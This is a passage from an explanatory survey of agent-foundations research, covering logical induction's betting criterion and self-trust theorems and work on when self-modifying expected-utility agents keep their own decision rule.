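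Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor obtained the second property by treating it as a forecasting problem. A forecaster sees the results of small computations and must predict those of large ones, which may arrive only after many more predictions are due. They show why such delays cause trouble. Suppose a single distant digit of π determines whether the next billion claims are all true or all false. A forecaster that cannot compute the digit should give each claim a probability of 50%, but all billion predictions will then be wrong in the same direction. Their algorithm therefore scores forecasters only on claims spaced so far apart that each result arrives before the next scored prediction. It converges on the best possible predictions, though with very weak bounds on how long this takes.

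According to MIRI, the methods for achieving one property did not seem to help with the other. Logical induction has both properties, which follow from a single condition about betting.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ and must buy or sell shares in φ at that price. A share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% corresponds to a price of 30 cents. The condition on these prices involves four ideas:

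- A *deductive process* is a program that slowly reveals theorems. On day n, for example, it might have listed everything that arithmetic proves in at most n characters.
- A *trader* is a sequence of rules, one for each day, that turn the prices so far into orders to buy and sell.
- A trader is *efficient* if it can produce its rule for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial, such as n² or n³.
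- A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

A trader's shares and cash have a total value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, which means it risks a limited amount and can gain an unlimited amount. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

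A trader can profit even from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering such prices, the trader could repeat the trade forever.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes this condition as a weak version of the classical demand that no bookmaker can be guaranteed to win. An efficient bookmaker may win something from a logical inductor, but cannot win arbitrarily large amounts without risking arbitrarily large losses. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that they and earlier writers wanted from a reasoner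 under logical uncertainty. They designed logical inductors around two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from those two.

### A market with prices that are too low

Suppose each day brings a new claim that some program will fail a safety test. The market prices every claim at 10 cents, but 30% of them prove true. A trader buys one share, waits until the deductive process settles the claim, and then buys a share in another claim. If 30% of the claims it buys are true, then after 1,000 settled claims it has paid $100 and received about $300, for a gain of about $200.

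The trader's gains have no upper limit, but its losses do, because it never holds more than one unsettled share and a long-run frequency of 30% means its losses can exceed its winnings at only finitely many points. It therefore exploits the market. Buying a share every day could be too risky, because if each claim took twice as long to settle as the one before, unsettled shares would pile up, and there would always be a plausible world in which all of them were worthless.

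| Price in cents | Profitable order | Average gain per share in cents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | buy | 20 |
| 25 | buy | 5 |
| 29 | buy | 1 |
| 30 | none | 0 |
| 45 | sell | 15 |

Even a profit of one cent per share adds up without limit, so a logical inductor's prices for new claims must approach 30 cents. Any sequence of prices that stayed at 10 cents would, by definition, not be a logical inductor. The trader's purchases do not themselves push the price up, the way they might on a stock exchange.

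Traders can also exploit a price of 30 cents. Suppose a trader can quickly sort the programs by their code into two equal groups, and 50% of the first group fail the test but only 10% of the second. If every claim costs 30 cents, the trader can buy shares in claims about the first group and sell shares in claims about the second, gaining 20 cents per share on average. The prices must therefore approach 50 cents and 10 cents. The overall frequency is the right price only if no efficient method can pick out claims that are true more or less often than the rest. The 10% result for digits of π also depends on this assumption. As Yuan notes, mathematicians have not proved that all ten digits are equally common in π.

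A trader can also select claims by price, so if claims priced at about 1 cent came true 5% of the time, it could profit by buying only those. A logical inductor is therefore calibrated in the long run at each price where the frequency of true claims converges. This helps with the earlier problem of a parent that is calibrated over all designs but wrong about the ones it builds. If an efficient test can separate the risky designs from the safe ones, a logical inductor will eventually price them differently.

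### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that simulates its own opponents. On each day n, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds a trader to its list. It works through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it has used the number of steps that its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader eventually appears on the list.
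2. It caps the traders' losses. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in a plausible world. A copy stops trading once the original trader's losses reach the copy's budget.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's orders for that day would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

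The large trader's total gain stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it does not exploit the market. The weights also limit its total losses to $2. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and the large trader would receive a fixed fraction of these. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

A small example shows how the prices come to reflect experience. Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence for sale each day. At price p, trader 1 orders 0.3 − p shares and trader 2 orders 0.9 − p shares, where a negative order is a sale. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the combined order is 0.375 − 0.75p. At 50 cents this is zero, because trader 1 sells exactly what trader 2 buys. If 30% of the sentences prove true, trader 2 loses money. Once it has lost $10, its copies with budgets up to $10 have stopped trading. This leaves trader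 2 with about a thousandth of its original weight, and the price is then 30.03 cents.

With many sentences, the algorithm needs prices that work for all of them at once. One can define an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the large trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between $0 and $1. If the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain anything.

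The theorem does not show how to find the prices, so the algorithm tries one list of prices after another. For 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists, and checking one list could involve about a million combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* points out that "computable" here means computable by a hypothetical machine with no fixed limit on time or memory. A stricter definition of efficiency, such as one that allows traders only about n² steps, would make the algorithm faster but its probabilities less sensible.

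The way the algorithm updates its beliefs is also not very transparent, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. Designers could prove that their agent meets the criterion and still be unable to explain why it became more confident in a particular successor.

### Confidence that arrives before proof

Suppose one can quickly write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. Otherwise, the price of φₙ on day n would be below, say, 99 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, gain at least a cent, and repeat.

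Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust the results of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced them without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust new ones that he could not prove himself. A logical inductor can likewise learn that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. By day n, it is nearly certain of this for input n, even if running the program on that input would take until day 2ⁿ.

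This partly solves the problem of the parent with the boiler. Suppose on day n the successor considers an action bₙ and searches for a proof in T that bₙ is OK, with a limit on the proof's length that grows quickly from day to day. The parent would like to know that if this search succeeds, then bₙ is OK. T proves this conditional sentence for every n. If the search succeeds, T proves that bₙ is OK, and the sentence follows. If the search fails, T can prove that it fails by going through the whole search, and the sentence again follows. The parent doesn't have time to do either, but it can quickly write the sentences down. If it is a logical inductor over T, its confidence on day n in the nth sentence therefore approaches certainty as n grows.

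Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because each sentence concerns one search of limited length. But the parent cannot become certain of all the sentences at once. If the actions keep including one that T proves is not OK, T cannot prove the general claim that all the sentences hold, and a logical inductor assigns a limiting probability below 1 to every sentence that T does not prove. The same applies to "the successor never issues a forbidden command" if this is true but unprovable. Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that a computable method that avoids such doubts has to give up something else.

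Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over T is nearly certain by day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols. A reasoner that trusted every system until it saw a contradiction could also achieve this. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems that a program can list quickly, long before anyone finds the contradictions.

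Agents that rely on this kind of confidence can still procrastinate. Suppose that on each day n an agent presses a button unless a logical inductor assigns at least 99% probability to the claim that someone will press it after day n. If agents pressed it infinitely often, every such claim would be provable by simulating the agents until the next press. The logical inductor's probabilities for these claims would then approach 1, and the agents would stop pressing. They therefore press the button only finitely often. From some day onwards, nobody presses it, even though the logical inductor always assigns at least 99% probability to a later press.

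A deadline prevents this. Suppose each agent presses the button unless the logical inductor assigns at least 99% probability to someone pressing it within the next year. If the agents stopped for good, every later claim that someone will press it within a year would be provably false. The probabilities of these claims would approach 0, and the agents would start pressing again.

### What the reasoner expects to believe later

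A logical inductor is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe the probabilities it assigns. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to predict its current probabilities accurately, with a margin of error that shrinks over time. This property resembles Christiano's reflection principle, except that a program can satisfy it. They also prove results about its later probabilities, which matter more for self-modification.

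Let Eₙ(X) be the expected value on day n of some quantity X between 0 and 1, calculated from that day's prices. For each day n, choose a later day m by a fixed rule, such as m = 2n or m = 2ⁿ. For any quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on that a program can define quickly,

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)) → 0 as n grows.

Today's expectation therefore agrees, in the limit, with today's expectation of the later expectation, and the same holds for probabilities. Suppose the parent gives successor B a 60% chance of working and thinks that further analysis is equally likely to raise this to 95% or lower it to 25%. The average of the two later values is 60%, which matches the parent's current probability.

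If the expected later probability were 70%, a trader could make a profit without risk. It would buy a share in "B works" for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a promise to pay whatever that share costs on day m. On day m, it would sell the share and use the money to keep the promise, gaining 10 cents whatever the price. One writer of the commentary on Arbital describes the resulting attitude by saying he knows that his future self will think his present self foolish, but on any particular question he does not know in which direction his view will change.

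Agreement on average is not yet trust. A reasoner might expect a random disturbance to move its probability for "B works" from 60% to either 95% or 25%. The average would be right, but the reasoner would have no reason to trust the later figure. The self-trust theorem rules this out. Roughly,

Eₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and "≳" means "at least, up to an error that vanishes as n grows". If the parent learned only that it would later give "B works" more than 95%, it should now give it at least about 95%.

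The Vingean principle calls for this sort of trust. By day m, the reasoner has seen more theorems and taken more traders into account. On day n, it does not know what it will conclude on day m, but it expects the conclusion to be well founded.

### Why exact knowledge would bring back the paradoxes

The rough version of the theorem is false if read literally. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day m, my probability for φₙ will be below 50%". If the reasoner learns that this probability will be at least 50%, it can conclude that φₙ is false. It should then give φₙ a probability of 0, even though its later self will give φₙ at least 50%.

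The exact theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition "more than p" with a gradual one. Let w be 0 if the later probability is at most p, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, where δ is a small positive number. Between these points, w rises in a straight line. Then

Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w).

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a later probability of 95.3% gives w = 0.3. If the parent's expected value of w is 0.4, its probability for "B works" must be at least about 0.95 × 0.4 = 38%.

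For the paradoxical sentence, the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, and no efficient method can tell whether it will be above or below. If the reasoner learns only that the later probability will be very close to 50%, it also assigns the sentence a probability of about 50%, but if it learns that the later probability will be exactly 50%, it gives the sentence almost no chance of being true. It can therefore trust its later beliefs in general and still recognize that they will be wrong in this case.

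The market needs the same restriction to have any prices at all. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", and suppose a trader buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise. This trader profits at any price, because χ is true whenever it buys and false whenever it sells. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys χ at 49 cents and sells it at 50 must then do neither at some price in between.

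"Logical Induction" illustrates the result with a brain scanner that can measure a person's beliefs precisely. Someone tells the person, "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, their probability should fall, and if they become confident that it is false, it should rise. Their probability ends up so close to 80% that they cannot tell whether the scanner will find it below 80%.

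### One choice of successor

These results describe what happens as n grows, but the parent has to choose its successor on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. All the theorems would still hold if every price on day 23 were 0, or if the prices for the first trillion days were nonsense. So if the parent chooses on day 23, the criterion allows it to be certain, without any reason, that B cannot fail.

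The algorithm does better than the criterion requires, because its construction limits how much each copy of a trader can gain by any day. The large trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 of its money in total, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. Suppose the trader who buys from the market at 10 cents is trader 20 and is never down by as much as $1. It can gain at most about $6.3 million. If it gains 20 cents a share, the market could keep its bad prices for about 31 million settled claims before the trader reaches this limit. A realistic trading program would come much later on the list, and each further place doubles the limit.

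Levine suggests that an agent use logical induction when it meets an unfamiliar program. The agent could, for example, assign a probability to the sentence "the other program will cooperate" and revise it as it learns more theorems. This makes the agent's growing confidence mathematically precise, but the logical induction criterion does not limit the agent's error when the two programs meet.

The criterion also allows any finite number of mistakes, because a trader can gain at most $1 per share from each. In the earlier example of an agent that made a million judgments, only 100 of which concerned successors, a logical inductor could get all 100 wrong. Its calibration results apply to infinite sequences of claims, and the strongest requires the reasoner to learn the outcomes of earlier cases before it predicts the next. A parent that makes one irreversible choice gets no such feedback from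 it. The parent could learn from a long series of small, harmless programs, but it would have to assume that its successor resembles them and that it has seen enough of them.

In the theorem, the probabilities on days n and m come from the same program, which has run for longer by the later day. If an agent rewrites itself and its successor uses a different algorithm, the theorem does not apply to the successor's beliefs. The parent might still learn to trust the successor from its record, as Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan. In the discussion below Yuan's article, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, argues that a logical inductor would have to become at least as accurate as any efficient method for making accurate mathematical judgments, because that method could be used to trade against it. But a successor that is much smarter than its parent may use methods that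 are not efficient in this sense. The argument about the boiler avoids this difficulty only because the successor's claims come from proofs in a system that the parent already uses.

Trusting a successor's beliefs also does not settle whether to build it, since the successor may have different goals or make decisions differently. Whether an agent built on a logical inductor would want to keep its own decision rule is a question for work on tiling. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about what to think about. The parent in the earlier example could gain up to 27.72 by finding out, before choosing, whether successor A works. A logical inductor would keep assigning probabilities to sentences by its fixed procedure and could not choose to put more effort into determining whether A works.

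## When an expected-utility maximizer keeps its own decision rule

To choose a successor, an agent also needs a rule for turning its probabilities and values into actions, usually maximizing expected utility. If the agent can modify itself, following this rule may lead it to replace the rule. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which the agent would keep it. Armstrong had argued that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but he had not shown that such agents would choose not to modify themselves. Demski and colleagues offer theorems that they would choose this under certain conditions, and describe the theorems as mathematical sketches.

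### Trust as having no wish to interfere

In their definition, one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two can be the same agent at different times, so a robot that could rewire itself tonight trusts its later self if it sees no gain in rewiring. Trust is relative to which modifications are available. A robot might leave its later self alone if the only alternative were to switch it off, but correct one of its later self's habits if it could.

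An agent's properties tile if the agent trusts its later self even though it could remove those properties. Demski and colleagues don't expect a single desirable property to tile by itself. An argument that the agent will keep such a property relies on other facts about the agent, which must also persist, so researchers have to study the whole design.

They have four applications in mind. Trust between an AI system and its later versions would preserve its safety properties. Human trust in an AI system is a version of the alignment problem, where the question is whether people would have reason to wish a proposed design were different. An AI system's trust in humans is related to corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down without trying to influence their decision.

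Self-trust can also test the rationality of agents in general, by whether an agent would keep its own decision rule. Causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, fails this test in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum in an open box. The theory recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can no longer change their contents. But an agent that follows the theory would, if it could, rewire itself before the prediction to take only the closed box.

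### Committing beforehand

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on the forum LessWrong. It recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads.

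Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that updates on the result will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would have preferred to rewire itself to pay. An agent that follows UDT pays without rewiring because it still evaluates its actions with its prior, the probabilities it had before the observation.

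UDT is therefore a natural candidate for a rule that an agent would keep. However, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, an earlier essay, mentions no tiling theorem for UDT and concludes that UDT's stability was an open question.

The theory has two main versions. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, a table of responses to every possible observation. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and treats its other responses as uncertain. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that presses a red or green button, has its memory of the press erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for a mixture.

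A UDT 1.1 agent compares the possible policies and presses green both times. A UDT 1.0 agent may believe there is an 80% chance that its other press is red. Pressing green then has an expected value of 0.2 × $10 = $2 and pressing red has an expected value of 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. This agent has a good reason to modify itself, because pressing green now and rewiring itself to press green next time would be worth $10.

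### Two theorems that assume too much

Suppose one robot solders a wire so that it will turn left at a fork, while another only pretends to solder and then turns left anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that both robots do equally well because they behave identically from the outside. Some assumption like this is necessary because an environment could otherwise give agents worse outcomes just for keeping their decision rule.

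Assuming fairness, the theorem for UDT 1.1 is easy to prove. For every policy that includes a self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and is worth just as much. UDT 1.1 can choose that other policy directly, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single maximization, so it has no later decisions to trust. This conflicts with the Vingean principle. Realistic agents also have to do new thinking when they meet a new situation.

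UDT 1.0 leaves later responses open, but the simplest theorem about it needs a second assumption, that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, each single response in it also looks at least as good as the agent's actual response. This rules out the button example, where pressing green twice beats pressing red twice but a single green press looks worse than a single red one. If the agent wanted to modify itself, the fairness assumption implies that an equally good policy would exist without the modification. By the second assumption, the first step of that policy would look at least as good as self-modification, so the agent could not strictly prefer to modify itself.

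Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too, because the agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good" rather than from how it makes decisions.

### Trusting a choice that one has not yet made

Their main theorem about UDT 1.0 gives the agent a reason for its trust. Suppose a robot will reach a fork tomorrow. Today it can take various ordinary actions, or it can rewire itself to turn left or to turn right. Call an ordinary action today together with an action tomorrow a pair. The theorem makes five assumptions:

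- A modification changes only one response, which belongs to a different observation from the present one, and cannot force further modifications.
- Rewiring itself to turn left is worth exactly as much to the robot as pretending to rewire itself and turning left anyway.
- The robot considers its best action today, combined with "whatever tomorrow's half of the best pair turns out to be", at least as valuable as the best pair it can name.
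- The robot is certain that the action that looks best tomorrow, considered by itself, is also tomorrow's half of the best pair.
- The robot is certain that tomorrow it will take the action that looks best by itself.

Suppose that turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 5, and that today's action matters only if it rewires the robot. We can follow the argument for the option of rewiring itself to turn right:

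1. This is worth as much as pretending to rewire itself and turning right, which is 5.
2. That is at most the value of the best ordinary action today combined with turning right, again 5.
3. That is at most the value of the best pair, which is 6.
4. By the third assumption, the best ordinary action today combined with "whatever tomorrow's half of the best pair turns out to be" is worth at least 6.
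5. By the fourth assumption, the robot can replace this description with "whatever looks best tomorrow by itself" without changing the value.
6. By the fifth assumption, the robot is already certain that it will act this way, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the value of taking the best ordinary action today and leaving tomorrow's choice open.

Leaving the choice open is therefore worth at least 6, while rewiring itself to turn right is worth 5. Rewiring itself to turn left is worth 6, so the robot may be indifferent between that and leaving the choice open, but it never strictly prefers the rewiring. To conclude this, the robot needs to know only the rule by which it will decide, not which way it will turn.

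### Where logical uncertainty enters

Demski and colleagues call the third assumption Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. A logically omniscient robot satisfies it trivially. It knows that tomorrow's maximization will produce "left", so "left" and "whatever I later choose" are both worth 6.

If a limited robot thinks tomorrow's computation is equally likely to produce "left" or "right", it values leaving the choice open at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5. Rewiring itself to turn left is worth 6, so it rewires itself, and the argument fails at step 4 even if the other four assumptions hold. In an example this small, the robot could compare 6 with 5 today. This uncertainty is more realistic when tomorrow's choice involves thousands of options and a long calculation that the robot can't check in advance.

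If the later calculation really does go wrong half the time, the robot's doubt is justified and it gains by committing to its choice now. If the calculation is reliable, the rewiring is a mistake, because the robot can no longer respond to anything it learns by tomorrow.

Uncertainty can also favour leaving the choice open. Suppose turning right is worth either 10 or 0, with equal probability, and the robot will have worked out which by tomorrow. It will then turn right if that is worth 10 and otherwise turn left, which is worth 6, so its later choice has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. This satisfies the assumption, which requires a value of at least 6. However, the robot must expect its later conclusions to be well founded, which is the kind of self-trust that a logical inductor acquires in the limit.

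Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption is "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent must either know exactly how good its later action will be or overestimate it, though it does not have to know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

It may be slightly too harsh to say that the theorem requires omniscience. Deep Blue's programmers could reasonably expect its moves to be at least as good as any they could name themselves, though it was not omniscient. But they didn't need this to be true in every position, whereas the theorem requires it for every pair of observations and every set of actions. Even a small shortfall can give the agent a reason to modify itself.

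The theorem is useful for the claim in the MIRI agenda because it singles out one kind of estimate, the value an agent places on its own later choices. Designers who wanted to verify the agent's reasoning about successors specifically would have good reason to examine those estimates.

The theorem has other limits. It involves the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which Demski and colleagues suggest handling with Christiano's system of self-referential probabilities, but no program can compute that system. They think much larger modifications should be possible to allow, but expect some restrictions to remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

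The theorem also covers only very simple modifications, each of which replaces one response with a fixed action. Building a more intelligent successor would instead replace the process that produces the responses. In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He considers this an incremental improvement.

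### Logical inductors that trust their own actions

Sam Eisenstat had found a limited tiling result for logical inductors by 2018. His agent takes action 0 or action 1 each day, forever. Its utility is a computable function of the whole action sequence. Later actions affect the utility less and less, so he rescales it to keep each new day's stakes from shrinking to nothing. The traders in the inductor's market receive a record of the agent's past actions. After 100 days there are about 10³⁰ possible histories, and without the record the traders might never find the sentences about the one that happened.

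The result requires a condition much like Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent must learn to give "I take an action" the same value as the particular action it takes, even when another algorithm chose its last few actions. If it does, then in the limit it expects to gain nothing by letting any efficient algorithm take over its choices for a fixed number of days.

The condition fails in some environments. Suppose the environment predicts the agent's action and gives 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The agent always gets 0, so it learns that "I take an action" is worth 0. But when it recalculates past days with the other action filled in, it finds that each action would have yielded 1 about half the time, so it values each particular action at 0.5. If the environment continues to predict the original agent after a rewrite, the agent has an incentive to modify itself. This environment is unfair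 in the earlier sense, since it penalizes a particular way of choosing.

Recalculating the past causes a different problem when predictors are involved. The calculation changes the agent's action while holding every prediction of that action fixed, so the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent could instead calculate the expected utility conditional on taking certain actions, but this is unreliable for long sequences. If each action has a probability of 50%, a particular sequence of 20 has a probability of about one in a million, and dividing by so small a number magnifies any error.

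A more serious limitation is that the proof requires the agent to work out in advance the actions of the algorithms it compares with itself. This excludes algorithms about as powerful as the agent, and even simple ones that respond to what happens in the environment. An agent that trusts only what it can simulate avoids most of the problem that the Vingean principle poses.

The trust also extends only over a fixed number of days. The proof establishes trust for one day, then two, and so on, and each extension depends on the agent's estimates being accurate enough at every step. If the period grew over time, new conditions could arise faster than the agent learned to satisfy the old ones. The post explaining the result compares the agent to someone who is sure that anyone who keeps swimming will reach a distant island, but who stays on the shore because they do not fully trust themselves to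 keep swimming.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* avoids some of these problems by having the agent look only one step ahead, to its next action and the next version of its code. The agent only needs to be able to work out another program's next move when the time comes, rather than simulate that program's whole future, so that it can copy the move and keep its own decision rule.

In an example from the post, a fair environment rewards an agent for performing the hamster dance. The agent is not sure of the steps, but another program knows them. If the agent can compute the program's next step, it can perform the step itself. If it cannot, it has a reason to turn into the program. A parent agent likewise cannot compute the moves of a smarter successor, so handing over control may be the right choice, but the parent cannot use an argument that relies on copying to determine when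 it is.

The argument in the post also fails if the agent sometimes acts at random, yet the agent needs to do so to get sensible estimates for actions it would otherwise never take. The argument relies on exact equalities that logical inductors satisfy only in the limit. After a commenter questioned the assumption about trusting one's future beliefs, the post's author became less confident that this assumption held in general.

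### What to commit to before one has thought

UDT is also difficult to combine with logical induction because it relies on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that asked what it would have wanted to commit to on day 1 might be relying on arbitrary prices. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski acknowledges that needing a prior is a real drawback of UDT, and that one of the main questions for its supporters is which mathematical truths the prior should already include.

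Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated on its later thinking, except where it has good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts. The right choice for the agent depends on how Omega decides whether to pay the $100.

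The agent should use the evidence from the practice tosses only if Omega does. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the probability h of heads. Being willing to pay is then worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive if h is below 10/11. If Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of handing over the $10, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should always pay, just as with a fair coin.

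An agent that learns by thinking needs an equivalent of the practice tosses. Demski and colleagues propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs, which changes as it thinks. But on any given day, a logical inductor has worked out real prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all those prices is much longer than any of those sentences, so the agent has no meaningful probability for the claim that its beliefs will take a particular form.

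Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which he has not published himself, fills this gap. It leaves the prices of short sentences unchanged, apart from rounding, and assigns prices to the very long sentences that describe complete price lists. These new prices must meet two requirements. If the agent learns tomorrow's price list, it must adopt the probabilities on that list. Its price today for any sentence must also equal the average of that sentence's prices on tomorrow's possible lists, weighted by how likely the agent considers each list.

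If the agent learns that tomorrow's list gives "successor B works" a probability of 95%, it moves to 95%, as Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who has just learned that list. The agent's thinking now looks like a series of ordinary observations, as UDT requires.

The requirements are still too weak, because an agent can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability 0 to any change that did occur, even though its prices for shorter sentences would probably allow for change. Demski and colleagues conclude that the very long sentences need further rules. One candidate, which they credit to Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general law should also believe each of its instances, however long the sentence stating that instance. They conjecture that some rules of this kind would make a tiling theorem possible.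 Demski and Soto had earlier adapted UDT to logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say the result was not a very good version of UDT and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

### A proposal to let the errors average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience* instead weakens Faith in Joint Argmax itself. It is an unsigned, undated note on the personal website of a mathematics doctoral student who gives only the name Ed. It cites a manuscript from September 2025 and was online by June 2026. There is no sign that anyone has reviewed it, so its proofs need checking before anyone relies on them.

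The note begins with the observation that if an agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, the rest of the argument by Demski and colleagues does not magnify the error. The agent therefore never expects to gain more than ε by modifying itself. In the fork example, ε is 0.5, which is exactly how much the robot gains by forcing itself to turn left.

The note next considers an agent that faces the same decisions in every round, with fixed average rewards, and learns what each pair of actions is worth. It uses a theory of bounded rationality by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer to argue that the average error over all rounds approaches zero. It gives similar arguments for errors in the assumptions about coordination and about the agent's knowledge of its own rule.

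The average error can approach zero even if the errors never stop. Suppose the robot undervalues its later choice by 0.5 in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and makes no other errors. After a million rounds it has made 1,000 errors, and the average is only 0.0005. But in each of those 1,000 rounds it preferred to rewire itself, and if the rewiring is permanent, the first of them would end the series. The result is therefore much more useful for an agent that can undo its modifications than for a parent that makes one irreversible choice.

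The main version of the argument also assumes that the probability of one response does not depend on what the agent does elsewhere. The note gives two ways to avoid this assumption. The agent can check that the action it chooses today is best whatever it does tomorrow, but the situation with the best overall outcome may not pass this check. Or it can commit to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely.

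The second option is less dangerous than it sounds for an agent that can rewrite itself, because the experiments need not include any rewriting. Under the fairness assumption, the robot can learn the value of rewiring itself to turn left by pretending to rewire itself and then turning left. This is useful for simple modifications, but a parent can't pretend to be a successor smarter than itself. The note also says that an agent that acts only once can't use the second option.

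The note still restricts each modification to a single response, and it assumes that the agent uses one system of probabilities throughout. It leaves open what happens when a successor has its own logical inductor and the parent would have to evaluate beliefs it does not share. Demski is working on a related problem, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He represents the progress of human science and philosophy as one logical inductor and the progress of AI as another, and asks when one should trust the other.

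## Testing a successor, or estimating its behaviour, without proof

The obvious alternative to this theory is to build candidate successors, measure their performance and keep the best. This avoids the Löbian obstacle and requires no tiling theorem, because no agent has to prove anything about its successor.

The main argument for testing is that proofs about useful modifications are out of reach. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, discuss a coding agent that might benefit from a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. No existing theory of language models would let anyone prove whether the tool will help, but trying it gives at least a rough answer.

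Tests also cover things that proofs leave out, because they run the real system instead of a model of it. They can expose a fault that nobody thought to rule out, which is a considerable advantage if Rushby is right that software-related aircraft incidents stem from flawed requirements.

Moser and colleagues show that a checker which accepts a modification only with a proof in some fixed, sound system will miss infinitely many real improvements. This is because a program can list every modification that has such a proof, but not every real improvement. The old program's only fault may be that it never finishes, and no finite check can confirm this in general.

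### Agents that rewrite their own tools

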